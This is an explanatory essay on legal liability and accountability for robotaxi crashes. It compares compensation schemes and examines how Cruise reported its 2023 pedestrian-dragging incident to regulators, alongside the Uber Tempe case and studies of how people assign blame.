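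If a defect and another person's conduct together cause an injury, that person's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, already had a corresponding article. The victim's own fault may reduce or eliminate the payment, so the outcome of the worked example would depend on national law. If a defect had delayed the taxi's braking and the court simply deducted the man's 40% share, the manufacturer would owe him 600,000.

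He would first have to show that the taxi was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A pedestrian can hardly inspect the software, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

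Releasing a better update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, so the injured man could not win just by pointing out that the company improved its braking a month later. But if a manufacturer controls its software and fails to supply an update needed for safety, it cannot use the usual defence that the defect arose after the sale.

The directive makes a manufacturer pay only if its car is defective. A taxi that brakes as well as anyone could expect, but still hits a person who stepped out too late, is probably not defective. In France, that person could instead claim under the Badinter law, because the directive leaves in place national claims based on grounds other than a defect.

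### Treating the software as a driver

Product liability claims are poorly suited to ordinary crashes. If a driverless taxi breaks a cyclist's wrist, paying a software expert to find the defect could cost more than her claim is worth. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman describes an alternative he developed with Widen. Courts would apply negligence law to everyday crashes, as they do with human drivers, and keep product liability for its more usual role.

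Holding driving software to a negligence standard requires a legal fiction, because only a legal person can be negligent. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a statute that creates a "computer driver". If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the law would treat it as negligent, and a company would pay. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi would only have to show that it turned across her path, without explaining which part of the software failed. The fiction also avoids a problem specific to the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Treating the software purely as equipment could shift decisions about liability away from the states.

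Widen and Koopman also want firm limits on blaming other people. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* deals mainly with cars that hand control back to a human. They warn that without clear rules on contributory negligence, the complexity of the handover could give companies "an overbroad liability shield". A robotaxi has no such handover, but its operator can make a similar argument about a pedestrian, another driver or a parked van.

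The main weakness of their proposal is that human care may be too low a standard. In the worked example, the taxi braked half a second later than its software should have. If an attentive person would have reacted no sooner, the computer driver was not negligent, and the operator's share falls from 10% to zero, even though better software would have spared the man. Widen and Koopman leave product liability available for such cases, but those claims again require expensive experts. Negligence also leaves courts to divide the damages, so it does not settle what happens to the missing driver's share.

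Treating the software as a driver would at least end the argument, often made by ride companies with human drivers, that they merely connect drivers with customers. In September 2026, an arbitrator rejected that argument and held Uber liable for a driver's negligence, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). A vehicle had struck and killed a 23-year-old woman after her Uber driver pulled over beside a highway in southern California, and her parents were awarded $40 million.

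A robotaxi company cannot blame an independent driver. But when one company supplies the car and another sells the ride, as Baidu and Uber do in Dubai, they may blame each other. The arbitrator's decision concerned a human driver and does not bind courts. No court appears to have published a ruling in 2025 or 2026 that divides damages between a driverless vehicle's operator and a third party.

### Making manufacturers pay for every injury

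Abraham and Rabin would make manufacturers of highly automated vehicles responsible for all injuries arising out of the vehicles' operation, regardless of who was negligent. Their model is workers' compensation, which American states adopted about a century ago, when industrial injuries were overwhelming the courts. It made employers responsible for injuries at work without proof of fault.

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a federal law creating a victims' compensation fund, financed by levies on manufacturers. It argues that once people no longer drive, basing liability and insurance on drivers' mistakes makes little sense, while proving a defect in every crash would be inordinately difficult. A single national scheme would also suit manufacturers better than the present differences between states, because they sell the same vehicle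 nationwide.

If the scheme covered the worked example, the man would not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the fund would pay him even if the speeding driver had no money. But Abraham and Rabin propose starting it only when 25% of all registered vehicles are highly automated, and keeping roughly the present rules until then. Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles in January 2026, in a country with well over 200 million. The scheme is therefore a long way off, and it does little for people who share the road with both robotaxis and speeding humans today.

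A fund can also weaken each company's incentive to improve safety. If ten manufacturers share the cost of all injuries equally, and one of them prevents a crash that would have cost the fund 1,000,000, its contribution falls by only 100,000. Levies based on each company's record would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which crashes to count against which company, and the arguments about fault might return.

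A levy on the manufacturer may also charge the wrong company. The manufacturer can improve the software, but if another company operates the taxis, the operator decides whether to send them past a school at 8:30 in the morning. The levy influences that decision only if the operator bears some of the cost under its contract with the manufacturer.

### Paying damages to the state

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks that making manufacturers pay victims would do surprisingly little for safety. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he imagines roads where every vehicle is automated and every accident involves two of them. In his example, when A's car and B's car collide, each person loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000.

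If each owner must compensate the other regardless of fault, A and B pay each other $25,000. The payments cancel, so each is still $25,000 worse off, as if there had been no liability. The result is the same if A's manufacturer compensates B and B's manufacturer compensates A, because each manufacturer recovers the cost from its own customer, through a charge per mile in Shavell's model. Both owners still treat a $50,000 accident as costing them $25,000, so they buy too little safety and, given how others behave, travel too much.

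For example, suppose a better braking system costs A $300 a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a collision by one percentage point. Its value to A and its value to society are

value to A = 1% × $25,000 = $250

value to society = 1% × $50,000 = $500

The braking system is worth its price to society but not to A. Shavell's remedy is to make each owner or manufacturer pay damages to the state instead of to the other party. A then bears a $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000, so avoiding the accident is worth the full $50,000 to A, and A buys the system.

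This argument applies less well to pedestrians. When a taxi hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm. Strict liability with full compensation shifts almost all of that loss to the operator, which would otherwise bear almost none of it. Shavell's finding that strict liability changes nothing therefore holds only for crashes between vehicles. He acknowledges in a footnote that accidents between drivers and pedestrians have a different structure, in which injurers can face strict liability while victims have a duty to take care.

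Making the operator pay the state could still affect the pedestrian's behaviour. In the worked example, the operator would pay 1,000,000 to the state and the pedestrian would receive none of it, so both would have the strongest possible financial reason to avoid the crash. In another footnote, Shavell writes that such a system can also lead people to choose the right amount of driving and walking, which no system of payments to victims can do.

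Shavell anticipates the obvious objection that his proposal leaves the injured without compensation. They could insure themselves, but insurance would weaken their reason to take care much as compensation does. It would also be hard to explain to a man who can no longer work why the state should get the 1,000,000. A child will not respond to the incentive and has not bought insurance, so the proposal would deny the child compensation for almost no benefit. The proposal is more persuasive for minor collisions between two companies' empty taxis.

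### Careless pedestrians and slower progress

Critics of full operator liability worry that people will take less care if they know a company will pay. In the earlier example, stepping out was worthwhile for the pedestrian only if the car failed to yield less than once in 10 million times. Suppose full compensation makes up for half of the harm, since no payment can undo the pain or restore a lost leg. The pedestrian then has half as much to lose, and the break-even point moves to one failure in 5 million, a difference nobody could detect from the kerb.

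Fear of a serious injury gives people a much stronger reason to take care than fear of a smaller award. Compensation might matter more for minor injuries, which money can almost fully make up for, or to someone who fakes a collision. But a robotaxi's camera recordings should expose many fakes, and a law can deny payment to people who seek out an injury, as the Badinter law does.

The other worry is that liability will delay a technology that saves lives. Marchant and Lindor (2012) warned that it could hold back even vehicles that reduced the number of accidents. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, called manufacturers' fear of liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment and considered the fear justified. Since 2020, liability has evidently not stopped Waymo, the largest American operator, from expanding rapidly in California, where an operator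 can owe much more than its own share of the damages. Smaller companies, though, may find one huge award much harder to survive.

Waymo's published record allows a rough estimate of what full liability to pedestrians would cost. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles. If each had cost $1 million, far more than a typical injury, and Waymo had paid for all of it regardless of fault, the bill would have been

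$7,000,000 ÷ 271,300,000 miles ≈ 2.6 cents a mile

Average human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance. At the same cost per crash, they would have owed about 34 cents a mile. These estimates leave out legal fees, punitive damages and every other kind of crash, but they suggest that the cost of compensating jaywalkers need not keep a safe fleet off the road.

The worry is more serious where a country applies the stricter rule only to automated vehicles. Operators would then pay for pedestrians' mistakes while human drivers did not, which could make the safer ride more expensive. If operators and human drivers both had to pay in full, as under the Badinter law, a company with Waymo's record would have an advantage of more than 30 cents a mile on these figures.

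## Who answers: accountability when someone else began the crash

An operator can compensate an injured person without explaining how the injury happened. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. She will reportedly receive between $8 million and $12 million (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). That money may cover years of care, but paying it neither informs regulators of what the car did nor prevents the next car from doing the same. Cruise handled both tasks so badly that it lost its permits, even though a human driver had begun the crash.

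### A crash in three stages

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Both pulled away when it turned green. A woman then started across the marked crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, knocking her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver fled.

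The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped with a rear tyre on her legs. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis, both of which Cruise commissioned.

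Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan. That is true of everything that happened to the woman who was hit, but it only partly settles who is accountable. The Nissan's driver, and to some extent the woman herself, caused the first impact, and the robotaxi had no part in it. The second impact would not have happened without both vehicles. By the third stage the robotaxi had stopped, and only its own software made it move again.

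Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the second impact depends on fractions of a second. The woman entered its lane about 6.6 metres ahead, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed

8.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 4.8 metres

to stop. The other 1.8 metres allowed it about 0.2 seconds to respond, but it took about half a second to send the braking command. The technical analysis accepted that immediate braking would have avoided contact. It also argued that a human driver could not have reacted fast enough, which is probably right.

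But the car's software had chosen its speed several seconds earlier. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing directly in front of it, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, it would have been several metres further back and would have needed about 5.8 metres to stop, including its half-second delay. A careful human driver could have held that speed without unusually fast reflexes.

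The Nissan is even harder to blame for the dragging. The robotaxi's software had lost track of the woman and registered the frontal impact as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this design because people had complained so much about its cars blocking streets. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. If it had waited another three or four seconds, a person could have told it to stay stopped.

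The technical analysis conceded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The California DMV (2023), which issues the state's driverless permits, wrote in its suspension order that the car's further movement "may have caused" further injury. Koopman thinks it undoubtedly made the woman's injuries much worse.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By 3.45 the next morning, at least 100 people at Cruise had learned about the dragging from a message in an internal chat. That day the company showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging began. City officials did see the dragging and asked about it, but California cities have no power to regulate robotaxis.

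Accounts differ on what state officials saw. The California DMV stated in its order that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had then moved again. Quinn Emanuel partly blamed a poor internet connection. In both accounts, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to let the video "speak for itself", and Koopman reports that they felt they had "dodged a bullet" when the regulators failed to notice the dragging.

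Cruise's staff also left the dragging out of their summary to the federal regulator, NHTSA, on a video call that morning, and technical trouble kept that part of the video from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But its written report, on a form asking for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", omitted the dragging, as did an update on 11 October. The first report to describe it came on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

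The best point in Cruise's defence is that it sent the agency the full video, since a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have done so. But handing over a video doesn't satisfy a duty to explain what happened. Cruise knew which few seconds mattered most, and an official with many crashes to review might never watch them.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its grounds that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came later:

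- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, accepted a settlement of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information. This was the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first proposed $75,000, as an earlier ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission records.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports.
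- In November 2024, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record, under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

These penalties come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the lowest figure reported for the woman's settlement. All of them punished Cruise for its reporting, and only the suspension dealt with how its cars drove.

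The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that nobody at Cruise intentionally misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise admitted a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove that the firm was wrong about each employee. But it shows why an inquiry that a company pays for cannot replace one by an authority that can charge it.

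Cruise's chief executive resigned, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The Nissan's driver, who had struck the woman first and left her in the road, had still not been caught by mid-2024.

### Tempe and the nearest human

By contrast, after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat but not the company. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, and sent the case back to Maricopa County, advising prosecutors there to have an expert establish what the driver could have seen.

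Prosecutors there charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time.

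Vasquez was at fault on any reasonable view. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the television show, saying it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. That would make her conduct a little less frivolous, but she still wasn't watching the road.

Critics are troubled by how much of the blame fell on the safety operator. Uber's managers had decided to rely on one person to watch a machine that seldom failed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the organisation.

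Arizona's governor banned Uber from testing in the state, and the company changed its software. But none of the people responsible for the design had to answer in court, and a guilty plea meant there was no trial at which lawyers could examine the design decisions.

Something similar can happen inside a company. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission of the dragging from Cruise's first written report to the last person to handle it, a paralegal who drafted and filed it with "little oversight". But Koopman notes that internal messages show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approving a draft that left out the dragging.

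A driverless car has no test driver, so the nearest person to blame is usually a pedestrian or another motorist. Cruise's staff spent the night after the San Francisco crash trying to draw attention to the Nissan. They had some reason to, since early coverage left the impression that the robotaxi had caused the whole incident. When Cruise published its lawyers' findings in January 2024, it still wrote that its car had "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. The Nissan's driver deserved the blame, but that did not explain why Cruise's own car had moved with a woman underneath it.

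### What an operator owes when someone else began the crash

A company whose vehicle hits someone should get help before it reports the crash. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the San Francisco crash. There is no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did, although remote staff had seen the collision on video. A human driver who hit someone and called only their employer would face serious questions, no matter how the crash began.

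An operator should then report everything its vehicle did, including after the first impact, without being asked, and preserve the evidence. Cruise downloaded data from the car, but Koopman found no mention of an orderly way to keep other records, such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs. If those records are lost, nobody can later establish whether a remote worker could have intervened.

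Investigators have to ask whether the vehicle could have reduced the harm, as well as who started the crash. Koopman criticises the technical analysis for changing its standard of comparison. It treated the robotaxi as a highly capable machine when defending its acceleration towards the woman, as an immature one when explaining why it lost track of her, and compared it with a human when assessing the braking delay. Almost any performance looks acceptable if the assessor can choose a new comparison for each part of the crash. An investigator should first choose a standard, such as a careful driver with the same sensor data, and apply it throughout.

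A pedestrian getting knocked into the next lane is foreseeable, even though Cruise's staff called the sequence an "insane hypothetical". A car can also stay still without predicting exactly how somebody ended up underneath it.

Finally, the operator has to correct the cause in every vehicle that shares it. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update about a month after the crash, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. The recall was the right remedy, but Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road until the suspension, 22 days after the crash, citing its overall safety record. A pause would have cost it some fares, but without one, a car running the same software could have dragged another pedestrian who fell under it during those three weeks.

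This last duty makes a company's accountability more valuable than a motorist's in one respect, because a company can correct many cars at once. A single correction at Cruise changed 950 cars, whereas only one car would have been driven better if the Nissan's driver had stopped, confessed and driven carefully from then on.

### Reports, tickets and licences

American federal rules concentrate on reporting. Under the order that applied in 2023, companies had to report certain crashes within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and file again the next month if they learned anything material. Each day a company fails to comply counts as a separate violation. NHTSA has since extended the one-day deadline to five days.

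These reports depend on companies describing their own crashes candidly, and they omit the mileage that insurance researchers at IIHS say outsiders need. Near misses and dangerous driving can also go unrecorded. In late 2023, 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* reported on internal emails showing that the agency lacked a good way to collect complaints from the public. Federal records might therefore omit an incident in which a pedestrian jumped out of a robotaxi's way.

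The agreement with Cruise shows that NHTSA can require more data. For two years, the company had to report every 90 days on its mileage in each postcode, significant software changes, known traffic violations (ticketed or not), and the benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. Oddly, the regulator demanded this information only after a company had given a misleading report. If every operator reported these figures, researchers could make the same comparison for Zoox and others that they can now make only for Waymo. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) moved toward such reporting for passenger services in that state.

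When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but it creates a record that the DMV can use to see whether one company's cars keep making the same mistake, and the DMV can then restrict the company's permit. For a company that earns money from thousands of cars, that is a more serious threat than a $200 ticket. But the system works only if officers write the notices and the DMV acts on them.

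Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before any crash happens. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If no one on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulators will be able to fine either company or suspend its permission, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do.

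British law would therefore have made it harder for two companies to blame each other, or for either to blame a test driver. It would also have allowed an independent investigation of the San Francisco crash whether or not Cruise was to blame for starting it. But this compares American rules already in use with British rules that are mostly not yet in force.

### Whom people blame

Companies often say that the public will blame them for crashes they did not cause, and experiments give this claim some support. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave more than 900 trial judges an account of a crash, varying whether a human or a self-driving system was in control. Judges assigned more liability to the self-driving car and treated an identical injury as more serious when a self-driving car had caused it. The study suggests that some judges may harbour "suspicion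 or animosity" towards the technology.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested how people assign liability when another driver is at fault. Participants still held the company behind an automated vehicle more liable than they held the driver or maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The proposed explanation is that an automated vehicle stands out, so people more easily imagine how it could have avoided the crash, and then blame the company for not avoiding it.

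Part of this apparent bias is sound. We learn that the Cruise car could have stopped by asking what the blameless vehicle could have done differently. The mistake is to ask this only about the automated vehicle, or to assume that a reasonable designer should have provided every escape we can imagine. Judges who assign more liability to an automated vehicle's company for an identical crash are inconsistent unless they can point to a relevant difference, such as the company's ability to foresee and prevent the same crash across its fleet.

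Studies conflict on whom people blame when a human shares the driving with an automated system. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to respond. The second result describes Vasquez's position well. Different scenarios and questions probably account for some of the conflict, so a company can't use either study to predict how a jury will react.

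When a vehicle has no human driver, people shift blame towards institutions. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* asked 396 people to divide blame for collisions with pedestrians among the vehicle, its user, the pedestrian, the manufacturer and the government. For fully automated vehicles, participants put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and government. Participants blamed the government more when the injuries were severe, which makes little sense if its rules were the same in both cases.

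*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai) found that people held passengers in driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. Participants expected them to have foreseen what might happen when they chose such a car, though they did not think these passengers had more control. This is compatible with the finding that robotaxi passengers receive little blame, since that little can still be more than ordinary taxi passengers receive. It is hard to see, though, what passengers could have done with this foresight except travel another way.

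These studies measure reactions to short written descriptions, whereas real cases involve lawyers, evidence and weeks of argument. Their most worrying implication is that companies may be less open when they expect unfair blame. Cruise's managers felt "under siege", focused on the Nissan, and avoided disclosing bad news for fear of more hostile coverage. If they had described the dragging on the first day, the coverage would have been terrible, but the company would have had a much better chance of keeping regulators' trust.

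### What other road users owe, and who holds the film

Other road users remain accountable even when operators are held to account. A driver who hits somebody must stop, help and give their name, and the Nissan's driver did none of these. Drivers also hold licences, so the authorities can ban or retrain them. Police in Denver were right to cite the motorist who rear-ended a yielding Waymo.

An adult pedestrian owes less, because walking threatens others less and requires no licence. Pedestrians can reasonably be expected to take ordinary care and to give the police an honest account after a crash, but they have no fleet to correct and don't owe the operator an explanation of why they crossed where they did. A nine-year-old owes only what parents and teachers can teach a child of that age.

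The difficulty is that the operator usually has the evidence. A robotaxi films everybody around it all day, and the operator can identify a jaywalker or a speeding driver far more easily than either of them can find out what the car's software did. Recordings can help bring people to justice, particularly drivers who flee, but they are not always enough to find them. In San Francisco, the robotaxi's camera captured the first impact, and police had still not caught the driver many months later.

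An operator can also choose which recordings the public sees, and where a clip starts and ends can change who looks responsible. The video Cruise showed reporters ended before the dragging. Koopman complained that Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash started too late, and without video of the crash, outsiders could not check what came before.

A fair rule would require an operator that uses its recordings to blame someone to give that person and the regulator the whole recording, from the vehicle's approach until it comes to rest, and the log of what its software detected and decided. The injured person should have the same access even if the operator says nothing. For a crash like the one in San Francisco, the recording would need to run from about eight seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, when she stepped onto the crosswalk and it kept accelerating, until about nine seconds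 after the impact.
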